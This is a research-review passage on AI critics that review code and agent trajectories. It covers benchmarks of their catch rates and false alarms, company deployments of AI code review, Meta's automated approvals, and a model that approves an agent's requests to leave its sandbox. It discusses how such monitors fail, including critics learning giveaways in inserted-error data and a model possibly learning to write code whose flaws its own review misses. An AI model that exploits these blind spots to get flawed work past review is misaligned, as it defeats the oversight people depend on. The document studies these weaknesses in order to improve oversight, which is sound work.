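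A critic can find the right problem and still fail the test. In one case, a human reviewer wanted to replace a 200-character database field with one that had no limit. Claude Code noticed that the limit could cause failures but suggested raising it to 400, so the revised code failed the test. The human suggestion was better, but a person who read Claude Code's comment would still have learned about the problem. About 82% of the tests inspect the text of the code instead of running it, which makes such mismatches more likely.

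CRBugBench avoids much of this by requiring only that the critic find a bug that somebody later fixed. However, it still includes only bugs that people noticed, and its tests date from 2015 to 2026, so people wrote much of the code. Agents may make different mistakes, so a critic's catch rate on their code could be higher or lower.

### What the catch rates mean for someone who relies on a critic

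A team that replaced its human reviewers with Opus 5 would catch many bugs that now get through, but would miss some that its reviewers now catch. In CRBugBench, the agent's first five comments included 321 of the 500 bugs that human reviewers had missed, but left out 102 of the 500 they had caught. People were relatively better at spotting problems that make code hard to maintain, and agents at spotting severe bugs and reliability problems.

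Yang and colleagues calculate that people and the agent together would catch 82.1% of the bugs. They add the later bugs that the agent caught to all the bugs that people caught before merging, which assumes that people review just as well when they have the agent's list. Tufano and colleagues' experiment gives reason to doubt that. If people with the list found only a quarter of the bugs that they would otherwise have added to it, the total would be about 74%, barely better than the agent alone.

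A reviewer can reduce this problem by reading the code independently where the agent is weakest: in large changes that mix several kinds of files, in bug fixes, and wherever the code depends on distant parts of the project. It also makes sense to check what the code does before reading the author's description, since a false description can mislead the reviewer and the agent in the same way. Asking a second model may not help with such a bug, since all the models agreed in the Selenium case.

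## Tests of models that review agent trajectories

Reviewers of agent trajectories often need to find where a run went wrong, in addition to judging the finished change as they would for a pull request. The error may occur dozens of steps before anything visibly fails. Models have become much better at finding it since 2025, but in long runs they still usually name the wrong step.

### Finding the faulty step

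*Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) introduces Who&When, a dataset of 184 records of failed runs by teams of AI agents. The agents were answering questions that required searching the web or reading files. A model reads the record of a failed run, then names the agent responsible and the step at which that agent made the decisive error. The decisive error is the earliest one whose correction would have led to success.

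*DeFA* (Deng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes one of these runs. At step 12, an agent retrieved a table that ranked films. At step 16, a second agent compared two rankings and overlooked the film *Demon Slayer*, so at step 19 the team reported five films in common when there were six. The correct answer is step 16, because the table was right and the final report only repeated the mistake.

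Zhang, Yin and colleagues had GPT-4o read the records in three ways. Reading the whole record at once worked best for finding the responsible agent, and was right 53.5% of the time. Reading one step at a time and stopping at the first apparent mistake worked best for finding the exact step, but was right only 14.2% of the time, compared with about 12% for a random guess. Repeatedly deciding which half of the record contained the mistake scored between the other two. In runs of more than 90 steps, all three methods found almost none of the faulty steps.

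In October 2026, Deng and colleagues ran these methods again with newer models and compared them with their own method, DeFA. It first maps which steps used the results of earlier steps. It then marks suspicious steps, traces each one back to its source and forward to its effects, and picks the step that best explains the failure. With the model GLM-5.2, the results on Who&When were:

| Method | Right agent | Exact step | Within three steps |
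|---|---|---|---|
| Whole record at once | 62.5% | 17.9% | 68.5% |
| One step at a time | 46.7% | 27.2% | 60.9% |
| Repeated halving | 54.9% | 31.5% | 60.9% |
| DeFA | 72.3% | 52.7% | 71.7% |

DeFA found the exact step about three times as often as a single reading of the whole record did, but it came within three steps barely more often. A single reading might therefore be almost as useful to a person who will read the surrounding steps anyway. However, about two thirds of the Who&When records have at most ten steps, so even a poor guess often lands within three steps of the right one.

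Longer runs are a harder test. For *LongRCA Bench*, Zhang, Feng and colleagues (2026) collected 1,140 failed runs averaging 156 recorded steps. In one, an agent planning a trip treated nightly room prices as two-night totals. A later check corrected a different mistake in the budget but left the lodging cost unchanged.

With DeepSeek-V4-Flash, five existing methods found the exact step in 30% to 36% of the Who&When runs but in 3% to 13% of these longer runs. The paper's own method reached 24%. On a subset of 200 runs, GPT-5.6 Sol scored between 13% and 30%, depending on the method. The two datasets also contain different kinds of tasks, so length may not explain the whole drop.

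People found the task hard too. When two student labelers reviewed the same run, they chose the same step only 40.3% of the time, and their choices were more than 20 steps apart 38.1% of the time. If their errors were independent and two wrong answers never coincided, each student would have been right about 63% of the time (the square root of 40.3%). Experts resolved the disagreements to produce the final labels, so GPT-5.6 Sol's 30% is best compared with about 63% for one person, not with 100%.

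### Scores that require no reading

Some failed runs contain no single wrong step. For example, an agent may hand a customer's request to a human when it could still have completed the request itself. A person labeling the run has to mark the error somewhere, and usually picks the point where the agent gave up, near the end.

Naagarajan and Streif (2026), in *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution*, show how much this can distort scores. On three sets of simulated customer service runs, a rule that always named the last step was right 67%, 88% and 96% of the time, beating every other method they tried. When they replayed 596 failed runs, only 66 (11%) contained an action that had made the goal unreachable. This definition of a decisive step is stricter than the one in Who&When, and the share ranged from 0% to 87% across benchmarks.

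A model can also lose points because its instructions leave out the labeling convention. Naagarajan and Streif instructed one model to mark where the agent gave up in cases where it had just stopped, and the model's accuracy on one set rose from 41% to 85%. Most of its apparent errors on that set came from using a different criterion.

Who&When is less vulnerable to guessing by position. Always naming the first step is right 16% of the time for its automatically generated teams, and always naming the last is right 12% of the time for its hand-built one. Applying each rule to its own group would score about 15% overall. In Deng and colleagues' tests, models that read the whole record at once found the exact step 15% to 18% of the time, hardly better than guessing without reading the record, but DeFA's 53% clearly requires reading it.

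Inserted errors create another shortcut. Who&When Pro, a newer dataset, contains 12,326 mostly short runs, each with an error the researchers inserted. DeFA found the exact faulty step in 80.3% of a sample of 300 runs. But *Auditing Failure Attribution* (2026) reports that a simple classifier, reading the reasoning from one step at a time, picked the faulty step in 95% to 100% of the runs from two of the agent systems. In one of these systems, the insertion had left no reasoning after the faulty step, so choosing the last step with any reasoning was right 99.7% of the time.

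GPT-4.1 found only 58.8% of the errors in that system, so a model not trained on such runs may not use the giveaway. A critic trained on them could easily learn the giveaway and little else. McAleese and colleagues looked for obvious traces of this kind in OpenAI's altered programs and found none, but every new way of inserting errors evidently needs the same check.

### Listing every error and judging the result

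A trajectory can contain several errors, and a reviewer may want to know about all of them. *TRAIL* (Deshpande, Gangal and colleagues, 2025) tests models on 148 trajectories from web research and software repair, in which experts marked 841 errors. The model has to list the errors, giving each one's location and assigning it to one of 21 categories, such as a badly formatted output or a poor choice of tool. The main score, joint accuracy, is the share of marked errors for which the model gets both the location and the category right.

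| Joint accuracy on TRAIL | Web research | Software repair |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, 2025 | 18% | 5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, single reading, 2026 | 22% | 4% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol with Sauron, 2026 | 44% | 10% |

The 2026 scores come from Sanayei, Dumitru and colleagues (2026). *Evidence-First Agentic Verification* describes their method, Sauron, which searches the record for evidence about one group of possible errors at a time. A separate check compares each claim with the part of the record it cites. Running Sauron with GPT-5.6 Sol costs about $5.70 per trajectory, twice as much as a single reading.

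Joint accuracy is a catch rate, so it doesn't penalize a model for reporting errors that aren't there. Sauron's advantage was smaller on a measure that does penalize false reports of an error category. On the web research tasks, it scored 0.53 on this measure, against 0.46 for a single reading. Some of its gain in joint accuracy may therefore come from reporting more errors. The software repair trajectories average over 600,000 tokens, which was more than several of the 2025 models could take in.

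Another kind of test requires only a verdict on the run, not the location of an error. For *AgentRewardBench* (Lù, Kazemnejad and colleagues, 2025), experts judged 1,302 trajectories of agents using websites. A model has to decide whether the agent succeeded, caused unintended side effects or got stuck in a loop. None of the twelve model judges tested had a precision above 70% for success, so about three in ten of the runs that the best judge approved had failed. By comparison, two experts gave the same verdict on success 89.3% of the time.

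The judges were far worse at recognizing side effects, like the emptied order table in the shop example. When a judge based on GPT-4o mini reported a side effect, it was right only about 7% of the time. The judges used models from 2024 and 2025, so newer models may do much better.

The record alone may not show whether an agent succeeded. *AJ-Bench* (2026) has 516 trajectories from 155 tasks and lets a judge act in the environment where the agent worked, for example by running its own searches. Judges that could act in the environment did consistently better than judges that only read the record.

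Sauron's results also suggest that access to the right evidence matters. Sanayei and colleagues gave it the record and the final state of the agent's environment for 100 runs by a personal assistant, along with a list of requirements. People had already judged whether the agent met each of the 2,586. With GPT-5.6 Sol, Sauron caught 97% of the unmet requirements, and 94% of its reports were right. In a separate test with planted faults, it caught 97% of the faults and raised false alarms on 2% of the clean versions. Two other judges that received the full record caught 74% and 84%, with false alarms on 7% and 13%.

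Removing the trajectory lowered Sauron's F1 score by 15 points on a 100-point scale, while turning off the checking of individual claims, which Sanayei and colleagues emphasize, lowered it by only 3. Most of the benefit in this test seems to come from reading the trajectory alongside the final state. The requirements were also written down in advance, which may matter because people reviewing an agent's work in practice often have to figure them out.

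### False alarms over many steps

Even a careful critic will raise false alarms if it reviews enough steps. Suppose it wrongly flags 2% of sound steps and its errors are independent. In a trajectory of 50 sound steps, it has a 64% chance (1 − 0.98⁵⁰) of raising at least one false alarm.

| Sound steps | Chance of at least one false alarm | Average number of false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 18% | 0.2 |
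| 50 | 64% | 1.0 |
| 156 | 96% | 3.1 |

To keep the chance down to 5% over 50 steps, the critic could wrongly flag only about one sound step in a thousand.

Real errors are rarely independent. If a critic misunderstands what a tool does, it may flag every step that uses the tool. Suppose its false alarms always come in blocks of five consecutive steps. A 50-step trajectory has ten such blocks, and if each has a 2% chance of being falsely flagged, the chance of at least one false alarm in the trajectory is 1 − 0.98¹⁰, or 18%. In the extreme case, the critic misunderstands the whole task in 2% of trajectories and flags every step of those and none of the others.

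All of these cases average one false alarm per trajectory. Dependence between false alarms only changes how they are spread across trajectories. When false alarms cluster, more trajectories have none, and a reader may be able to dismiss a whole cluster by checking one comment. But clustered false alarms can also be more convincing, because five comments based on the same misunderstanding look like five separate pieces of evidence.

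Who&When requires a critic to name one faulty step in every trajectory. A critic that must always do this will raise a false alarm on every sound trajectory. Who&When can't measure these false alarms because all of its runs failed.

Sauron's results give some idea of the real numbers, although it judges requirements instead of steps. It disagreed with the human labels on 65 of the 2,586 requirements, and in 48 of those cases it was stricter than the people were. These 48 objections amount to about one for every two runs. If they were scattered at random, 38% of the runs would have at least one. Many concerned the literal wording of a requirement, so a reader might consider them nitpicks.

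As with code, precision falls when flaws are rare. Suppose only 5 of 100 fifty-step runs contain an error, and the critic catches all five. If it also raises false alarms independently on 2% of sound steps, it will flag about 60 of the 95 sound runs, and only 8% of the runs it flags will contain an error. Naagarajan and Streif made a similar calculation for a monitor that uses a model's internal activity to detect failed runs. If it raises false alarms on 10% of successful runs, a quarter of its alerts are correct when 5% of runs fail, but only 6% when 1% fail. They recommend using the monitor to decide which runs people should review first.

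### Patches that leave something out

So far, the critic has looked for something the agent did wrong. Coding agents also often fail by not doing something, and then every step in the trajectory may look fine. *Groundability, Not Scale Alone* (Guo, Gu and colleagues, 2026) studied whether smaller or older models can review a stronger agent's work when this happens.

Researchers collected 154 trajectories in which GPT-5.4 tried to resolve issues in Python projects. Each trajectory ends with a patch, a set of changes to the code. The projects' official tests, which the agent couldn't see, showed that 101 of the patches were defective. Of these, 76 left out required work, 9 broke something that had worked before, and 16 contained no changes.

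One issue concerned Django, a widely used tool for building websites. A programmer can ask Django for the database entries in which a field is empty by setting an option called `isnull` to `True`, or for the others by setting it to `False`. Django was supposed to reject any other value. The agent added a check that, in simplified form, reads:

```python
if value not in (True, False):
    raise ValueError()
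```

This check correctly rejects a word such as `"yes"`. But Python treats the number 1 as equal to `True`, so `1 in (True, False)` is true and the check accepts 1 as well. The agent edited the right part of the program and added a test, so the patch looks complete. To find the bug, a reviewer has to think of trying 1, and nothing in the patch suggests doing so.

### What each kind of evidence did

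Guo and colleagues gave six models different kinds of evidence about the same patches. The models could accept a patch, reject it or say they were uncertain, and each decision was the majority of five votes. The researchers used 32 of the 154 trajectories, all from Django, to design the experiment and kept the other 122 for testing.

Models given only the issue and the patch accepted nearly everything. Llama-3.1-8B, the smallest, accepted all nine patches with omissions in the design set, and GPT-4.1 caught only 27% of the defects in that set. Adding the full trajectory didn't solve the problem, and Qwen-2.5-32B, for example, caught 17% of the omissions with it.

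The researchers then organized the evidence into notes that matched the changes to the requirements and listed possible omissions and risks. Nobody had checked whether these warnings were true. The notes for one correct patch included warnings that it modified test files and might change the program's behavior, which is also true of many good patches.

| Reviewer and evidence | Trajectories | Defective patches caught | Acceptable patches rejected |
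|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1, patch only | 32 | 27% | About 0% |
| GPT-4.1, unchecked notes | 32 | 91% | 86% |
| GPT-4.1, unchecked notes | 122 | 69% | 62% |
| GPT-4.1, official test results | 122 | 100% | 0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, unchecked notes | 122 | 70% | 75% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, official test results | 122 | 98% | 0% |
| Automatic checks, then Llama-3.1-8B | 121 | 76% | 66% |

With the notes, GPT-4.1 rejected 91% of the defective patches, but it also rejected 18 of the 21 good ones. The notes led it to reject nearly all patches and did little to help it tell good ones from defective ones. Llama-3.1-8B, with the same kind of notes, rejected good patches slightly more often than defective ones.

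A correct comment can help a great deal. The researchers removed part of the logic from 15 patches. When a comment named the missing part, Llama-3.1-8B's catch rate rose from 7% to 100% and GPT-4.1's from 53% to 100%. But every patch was faulty and every comment was correct, so a model that accepted every comment would also have scored 100%.

When Guo and colleagues took eleven votes from the same model instead of five, the share of correct decisions changed by only one to three percentage points on average. If each vote had an independent 70% chance of being right, going from five votes to eleven would raise the majority's accuracy from 84% to 92%. The votes evidently shared the same mistakes, so adding more helped little. A larger model wasn't consistently better either.

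With the official test results, GPT-4.1 and GPT-OSS-120B made no errors on the 122 trajectories. However, the same tests determined which patches counted as defective, and the instructions told the models to reject a patch if the relevant tests had failed. The models had essentially been given the answer, and the result shows that they could report it without being distracted by a plausible patch.

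Qwen-2.5-72B, however, rejected 47% of the good patches, perhaps because its version of the evidence still included the unchecked warnings. In a separate set of trajectories, Llama-3.1-8B rejected a correct patch in all five votes. In one vote, it wrote that the relevant tests had failed while quoting a line showing they had passed. Guo and colleagues suggest letting a program act on a clear test result instead of having a small model read it again.

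### Replacing the official tests

In practice, a reviewer doesn't have the official tests. Developers write them along with the correct solution, which doesn't exist yet when an agent is working on a new issue. Guo and colleagues therefore built a system that makes its own checks:

1. Reject the patch if the agent changed nothing.
2. Reject it if it introduces an error that software can detect without running the program, such as a name that the code never defines.
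3. Have a model write a test of the requested behavior, and keep the test only if the original code fails it because that behavior is missing. Then run it on the patched code, accepting the patch if it passes and rejecting it if it fails.
4. Send all remaining cases to Llama-3.1-8B.

The third stage worked as intended for an issue about the access permissions of uploaded files. The original code gave a file the wrong permissions and failed the test, while the correctly patched code passed. For another issue, the test covered only part of the required behavior, so a defective patch passed.

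Overall, the system caught 76% of the defective patches but rejected 66% of the acceptable ones, only slightly better than Llama-3.1-8B did with unchecked notes. It was wrong on 33% of the patches it decided on. A reviewer that rejected all 121 patches would be useless, but it would have been wrong only 26% of the time, because just 32 were acceptable.

Llama-3.1-8B, the last stage, produced 19 of the 21 false rejections. The automatic checks settled only 36 of the 121 cases.

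The generated tests were not very informative either. Of the patches that passed one, 30% were acceptable, about the same share as among all patches that changed anything, so passing added almost no information. Of the patches that failed, 82% were defective, compared with about 70% of all patches that changed anything. These comparisons are rough because the system couldn't produce a usable test for every patch, and the patches it could test may have been unusual.

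### Groundability and its limits

Guo and colleagues call a disputed claim groundable if the reviewer has access to an independent check that can settle it. The check must detect the flaw when it exists and must not report it in correct work. For example, "This patch accepts the number 1" is groundable because anyone with the code can try it, but "This patch may be incomplete" is not groundable as it stands.

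Their results fit this idea, but the evidence is narrower than the term suggests. The best results came from checks that were right by definition, and the researchers' own checks helped only a little. All the real defects came from Python projects. The experiments therefore support the claim that reviewers do well when they have a decisive check, but they don't show how often anyone could produce one.

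An automatic test may also share the agent's mistake. A model working from the wrong assumption that `(True, False)` excludes every other value might test the word `"yes"` but never the number 1. For this reason, Guo and colleagues used a separate model to write the tests. They also looked for tests that accepted the agent's patch but rejected the official solution, and found none. Tests that were too strict or too lenient were more common.

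Reviewers can often check a critic's claim about a trajectory by looking it up there. If a critic claims that an agent reported a balance of $200 when the bank's records showed $250, both numbers should be in the trajectory. Sauron's checks work this way. But the trajectory doesn't show whether a different action at step 16 would have made the run succeed. Testing that requires restoring everything to its state at step 16 and continuing from there, which is feasible in a simulated shop but usually impossible on a live website.

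### Whether a person would face the same limit

All the reviewers in Guo and colleagues' study were models, and in the main experiments they could only read the evidence. A person given only the Django patch could easily miss the problem too, unless they knew how Python compares 1 with `True`.

A person at a computer can usually check a critique's claim. For example, someone who reads "the number 1 gets through" can confirm it with one line of Python. OpenAI's experiments with contractors fit this, since critiques clearly helped only when people could run the code, though the experiments differed in other ways too.

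However, a reviewer who can run code still needs to know what to try, and reviewers in Dissanayake and colleagues' study often didn't. Vague warnings don't help with that, and a reviewer who receives many of them may start to reject good work, as GPT-4.1 did, or stop reading the warnings.

People can also settle some questions that tests can't. If the issue doesn't say how the code should handle the number 1, a reviewer can ask the person who wrote the issue. A colleague who knows the team's usual practices may notice a missing step. Models can ask questions too, but the models reviewing in this study had no one to ask.

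People may have more trouble reviewing a long trajectory than a patch, because they already overlook many errors in long trajectories and each check takes time. If a critic makes ten comments on a run and each takes three minutes to check, the reviewer needs half an hour. Some of the evidence may also be gone. For example, once ticket prices have changed, a reviewer can't check a claim that the agent overlooked a cheaper ticket unless the agent saved the page. Whoever sets up an agent can make claims about its runs easier to check by saving the pages it saw and the state of its files and databases before and after each change.

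## What happened when AI reviewers were put to work on code and agent actions

An AI reviewer that comments on every pull request takes up developers' time, so companies that use one must decide which findings are worth reporting. OpenAI runs a reviewer built into Codex, its coding agent, on every pull request in its internal repositories. By October 2025, the reviewer was also handling more than 100,000 pull requests a day from outside the company. Unlike its predecessor CriticGPT, it can search the whole repository and run code.

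Trębacz and colleagues found that when GPT-5 saw only the changed lines, it caught many important problems but also raised many false alarms. With access to the repository and the ability to run code, it caught more critical problems and raised fewer false alarms. Training a model specifically for code review improved the results further.

OpenAI accepted a lower catch rate to make the comments more reliable, because developers bypass a tool that is slow or often wrong. In *Rethinking Code Review Workflows with LLM Assistance*, a developer at WirelessCar says that people flooded with false positives start ignoring the feedback and then miss the real issues. OpenAI makes the opposite choice for the automatic checks it uses to train coding models, because false alarms there don't interrupt anyone.

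### When a comment is worth making

Trębacz and colleagues want the reviewer to make the comments that score highest on this formula:

*P*(correct) × *cost saved* − *cost of checking* − *P*(incorrect) × *cost of a false alarm*

The developer has to check the comment whether or not it is right. A false alarm causes further problems, such as a needless change to the code.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that catching a real bug saves 60 minutes, checking a comment takes 10, and a false alarm costs 15 more. If the comment has a 50% chance of being right, its expected value is 30 − 10 − 7.5, a gain of 12.5 minutes. At 20% it is 12 − 10 − 12, a loss of 10 minutes. The comment breaks even when

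*P*(correct) = (*cost of checking* + *cost of a false alarm*) / (*cost saved* + *cost of a false alarm*)

which is 25/75, so it pays only if it is right more than one time in three. Other comments need very different levels of confidence, even if a false alarm always costs 15 minutes:

| Possible comment | Minutes saved if right | Minutes to check | Worth making if the chance of being right is above |
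|---|---|---|---|
| An ordinary bug | 60 | 10 | 33% |
| A bug that would shut down the shop | 600 | 10 | 4% |
| A spelling mistake in a note | 1 | 2 | Never |
| An ordinary bug that is hard to confirm | 60 | 60 | Never |

The third row shows why a correct comment can still be a nuisance. Trębacz and colleagues give the example of a comment about a typo in a personal research notebook. They let users adjust the reviewer with written instructions, since a payment system and a notebook need different levels of caution.

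The last row is realistic too. In a talk about the reviewer, Trębacz described several occasions when a comment on her own code looked wrong until an hour of investigation showed it was right. Someone who gave up after ten minutes would have recorded a false alarm. She also said the experienced engineers OpenAI hired to evaluate comments found it very hard to judge them on code they didn't maintain. Estimates of *P*(correct) that rely on such judgments may therefore be too low for difficult bugs, and a reviewer tuned to those estimates would leave out some of the bugs that people most need help with.

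### Why acting on a comment doesn't prove it right

OpenAI also finds that authors inside the company change their code in response to 52.7% of the reviewer's comments. The reviewer comments on 36% of the pull requests written entirely by Codex, and 46% of those comments are followed by a change, compared with 53% of comments on pull requests written by people.

An author who changes the code after a comment usually finds the comment at least plausible, but may also make a small edit because that is quicker than investigating. At OpenAI, authors often have Codex help with the edit. An accepted suggestion can break something in another file, as the zero for days without orders broke the shop's monthly report. The comment then counts as a success even though it caused a bug.

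Conversely, an author may leave a correct comment for later or ignore it because the bug is unlikely to matter. The gap between 46% and 53% could mean that the reviewer is less accurate on AI-written code, that the problems there are less serious, or that people are less willing to change code they didn't write.

None of these figures shows how many bugs the reviewer misses. If it makes 100 comments and developers act on 53, the rate is 53% whether the code contained 60 bugs or 600. The reviewer made no comment on 64% of the pull requests that Codex wrote, and nobody knows how many of those were free of bugs. Trębacz and colleagues report that fewer merged pull requests now need a bug fix later. This is better evidence because it concerns bugs that got through review, but they give no numbers, and the code submitted for review may have improved over the same period.

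Other companies count success differently, so their rates aren't comparable. *Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review* (2026) counts a suggestion as adopted if a later edit in the same pull request changes the line it refers to. This would include suggestions where the author changed the line for another reason and miss those where the repair was made elsewhere in the file. *AI Code Review Requires Revision-Aware Evidence of Concern Resolution* (2026) distinguishes between applying a suggested edit, closing the discussion and repairing the problem, which such rates tend not to separate.

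Anthropic's *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code* (2026) describes a team of agents that look for bugs in parallel, check one another's findings and rank them by severity. A review takes about 20 minutes and costs $15 to $25. Anthropic runs it on nearly all of its own pull requests and reports that engineers mark less than 1% of the findings as incorrect. A spokesperson told VentureBeat that marking a finding as incorrect means actively closing the comment without fixing the problem. The figure therefore excludes false alarms that engineers ignore.

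Anthropic also reports that 54% of its pull requests now get substantive review comments, up from 16%. The AI reviewer's comments could account for the entire increase, so the increase doesn't show that people are reviewing more closely. In one case, the reviewer did help an engineer by flagging as critical a one-line change that looked routine but would have broken the login system of a live service. The engineer fixed it before merging and said later that they wouldn't have noticed the problem alone.

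### AI-written code is harder to review cheaply

Trębacz and colleagues also tested how the reviewer's catch rate depends on how much computing it uses. They took problems in OpenAI's code that an earlier AI reviewer had reported and people had confirmed, then varied how much the new reviewer could reason before answering. Even with a small fraction of the computing used to write the code, it found a large share of the serious problems. This supports the idea that checking code can take less computing than writing it.

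But the catch rate was lower on code written by Codex than on code written by people, and it fell faster as the researchers reduced the computing power. A company that uses less computing power for review may therefore lose the most protection on AI-written code, the kind it produces most. This difference may arise because AI-written code contains subtler bugs, or because the two sets of known problems differ in some other way.

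Like the benchmarks based on known bugs, the test can't measure how many other problems the new reviewer misses. It also can't show whether a new finding that results from extra computing is right.

Codex also uses the same underlying model to write and review code. Trębacz pointed out in her talk that the model might learn to write code whose problems its own review misses. To check for this, OpenAI compares how often the reviewer finds problems worth fixing in Codex's code and in human code. So far, OpenAI considers the reviewer similarly effective on both. The comparison would reveal a large drop in useful comments, but it would not show mistakes that the model makes when writing code and also misses when reviewing it.

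Trębacz and colleagues call over-reliance a serious risk because teams could start to treat a review without comments as a guarantee that the code is safe. Trębacz said OpenAI was already beginning to see this happen, though the problem wasn't yet prominent.

### What happened at other companies

Cihan, Haratian and colleagues (2024), in *Automated Code Review In Practice*, studied a reviewer based on GPT-4 at Beko, a maker of home appliances. They analyzed 4,335 pull requests from three software projects, 1,568 of them from after the company introduced the tool. The average time to close a pull request rose from 5 hours 52 minutes to 8 hours 20 minutes, but the projects differed:

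| Project | Closing time before | Closing time after | Human comments per pull request, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Online sales portal | 2 h 48 min | 4 h 38 min | 0.14 → 0.29 |
| Management platform | 6 h 6 min | 3 h 7 min | 0.37 → 0.08 |
| AI solutions hub | 20 h 22 min | 30 h 51 min | 0.50 → 0.49 |
| All three | 5 h 52 min | 8 h 20 min | 0.31 → 0.28 |

Cihan and colleagues suggest that pull requests took longer because developers had more comments to deal with. The tool made 3.65 comments per pull request, about 13 times as many as people did. But the study compares each project only with its own past, so other changes could explain some of the difference. For instance, much of the data comes from the summer, when many developers were on vacation. The average for all three projects also depends on how many pull requests each one contributed.

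The management platform became faster, and human comments there fell by more than three quarters. The tool may have caught simple problems before people had to mention them, or people may have reviewed less. One developer worried about the second possibility, saying reviewers might reason that "if any other issue exists, the bot would have written it."

Beko required developers to label what they had done with each comment. They marked 73.8% of the tool's comments (about 1,040) "resolved," which was supposed to mean they had implemented the suggestion, and 21.3% "won't fix." The researchers counted only 157 sets of edits after comments by the tool or a person. One set can address several comments, but Cihan and colleagues acknowledge that developers may have marked suggestions "resolved" without implementing them.

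The evidence from Ericsson is much thinner. Ramesh, Bose and colleagues asked nine experienced developers to use an AI reviewer in their daily work for 15 days (*Automated Code Review Using Large Language Models at Ericsson*, 2025). Four said it saved them time. Only two used it regularly, and two tried it just once. Four developers said unsatisfactory reviews sometimes merely explained the code, three said they concentrated on irrelevant areas, and two said they were factually wrong. The tool read only the changed lines and the function around them, and it used small Llama models that are now very outdated. Its poor reception is therefore weak evidence of what the same developers would think of a current reviewer.

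The ten developers in the WirelessCar experiment particularly liked starting from an AI review when the change was large. One expected to miss two issues with the tool instead of ten without it, while another worried that they might focus on the AI's suggestions and overlook something else. Several had trouble telling important findings from minor ones in the longer reviews. Some suggested using the tool earlier, before the author submits the change, or later, after a person has finished looking for problems. The researchers didn't count the bugs found, so the study can't show which expectations were right.

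### People approve more and comment less

Since then, AI-written code has grown much faster than the number of people available to review it. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company set a goal of doubling the number of merged pull requests per engineer. By the end of the study, AI wrote about 90% of pull requests. The number of pull requests had roughly tripled since early 2025, but there were only 1.5 times as many reviewers.

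| Share of pull requests | At first | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewed by at least one person | 89% | 68% |
| Reviewed by AI | About 19% | About 84% |
| Reviewed by a person who wrote a comment | About 39% | About 21% |
| Approved by a person without any comment | About 50% | About 50% |

The typical reviewer still commented in about three reviews a month, while their approvals without comment roughly doubled. A reviewer can read a change carefully and approve it without comment, but one with twice as many changes to approve probably has less time for each.

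The share of changes that developers later had to undo didn't rise. Developers were also no more likely to fix a bug soon after merging an AI-written change than to add a feature. The researchers take this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality. The AI reviewers may have made up for the missing human attention, but bugs could also be accumulating slowly, since many defects don't lead anyone to undo a change. The company had no comparable teams without AI review.

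Public data are mixed on whether people are reviewing less elsewhere. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* reports that by June 2026, human comments per line on AI-assisted pull requests had fallen to 36% of the early 2024 rate. The rate for pull requests without AI also fell, to 46%, so AI authorship alone doesn't explain the decline.

*3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (Agarwal, Miller and colleagues, 2026) found the opposite trend in a sample of public projects. In mid-2025, more than half of agents' merged pull requests had no human review. By early 2026, that share had fallen close to the 14% that is usual for human-written changes. However, the only person who looked at an agent's pull request was often the developer who had asked for it. If that developer counts as an author instead of a reviewer, agents' work gets less independent review than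 human work.

Agarwal and colleagues looked for possible explanations by using a language model to sort the arguments in 3,100 articles and online discussions, most of them about practice in 2025 and 2026. Many practitioners wrote that a heavy workload leads reviewers to skim, and that polished AI-written code makes them less suspicious. They disagreed about whether AI review improves quality. Supporters said it catches real defects, particularly ones that span several files, while critics said it misses important problems and creates false confidence. Some also worried that developers who stop reading code closely will lose the skill they need to review it. These are opinions from people who chose to write about the subject, including companies that sell review tools, so the sample can't show how common these problems are.

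### Informing a decision and replacing it

In all of these systems except some late changes at He and colleagues' company, the AI reviewer informs a person who then decides whether to merge. If the reviewer misses a bug, the person can still find it, and if it raises a false alarm, the person can dismiss it. When an AI reviewer approves work by itself, a problem it misses goes straight through, and the work can continue without anyone reading a comment. The important measure is then how often the AI is wrong compared with the person it replaces, rather than how much its comments improve that person's judgment.

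*Automating Low-Risk Code Review at Meta* (Adams, Banga and colleagues, 2026) describes how Meta went from using risk estimates for information to acting on them for some of its code. Its system, RADAR, first checks where a change came from and whether it touches restricted code. A model then estimates how likely the change is to cause a production incident (a failure in a live service). Finally, a language model reads the code and can approve the change only if every part falls into a safe category, such as removing unused code, and the model's confidence is at least 8 out of 10. Changes that fail a check go to a person.

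RADAR has reviewed over 535,000 changes and merged over 331,000. Developers later undid the changes it reviewed a third as often as other changes, and production incidents were a fiftieth as common. This shows that Meta can merge many routine changes without human review and have few incidents. Because RADAR was designed to select safe changes, the lower rates don't show that it reviews better than people do.

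Selection alone could produce a large difference in incident rates. Adams and colleagues say that Meta's risk model might flag the riskiest 10% of changes and catch 60% of those that cause incidents. The flagged changes would then cause incidents at 6 times the average rate (60/10) and the rest at 0.44 times the average (40/90), a difference of more than 13 times before any review. To measure what review adds, Meta could randomly send some of the changes that RADAR would approve to human reviewers instead.

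The paper says that RADAR reduced the median time to close a change by "over 330%," but a length of time can't fall by more than 100%. The figure may mean that changes reviewed by people took several times as long to close.

### A model that approves an agent's actions

Coding agents raise the same issue before there is a finished change to review. Codex normally works in a sandbox, a restricted environment where it can read files, edit certain folders and run local commands. To do anything outside those limits, such as contact a website, it has to ask the user for permission. These requests can interrupt a long task every few minutes.

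*Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that sends such requests to a separate model. The model approves or denies each action based on what the user wanted, the environment, the security rules and the action's likely effect. After a denial, it explains why, so that the agent can look for a safer way to continue. OpenAI's documentation calls this "a reviewer swap, not a permission grant," because only the reviewer changes and the sandbox keeps the same limits.

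A snapshot from inside OpenAI illustrates the effect on 10,000 actions:

| What happened | Actions |
|---|---|
| Stayed inside the sandbox, with no review | 9,280 |
| Went to Auto-review and got approval | 713 |
| Went to Auto-review and got a denial, after which the agent found a safer alternative | 4 |
| Went to Auto-review and got a denial, after which the agent stopped and asked the user | 3 |

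Under manual approval, people would have made all 720 decisions about leaving the sandbox. With Auto-review, the agent asked a person three times. People can probably give each question more attention when they get so few, but they never see the 713 actions the model approved.

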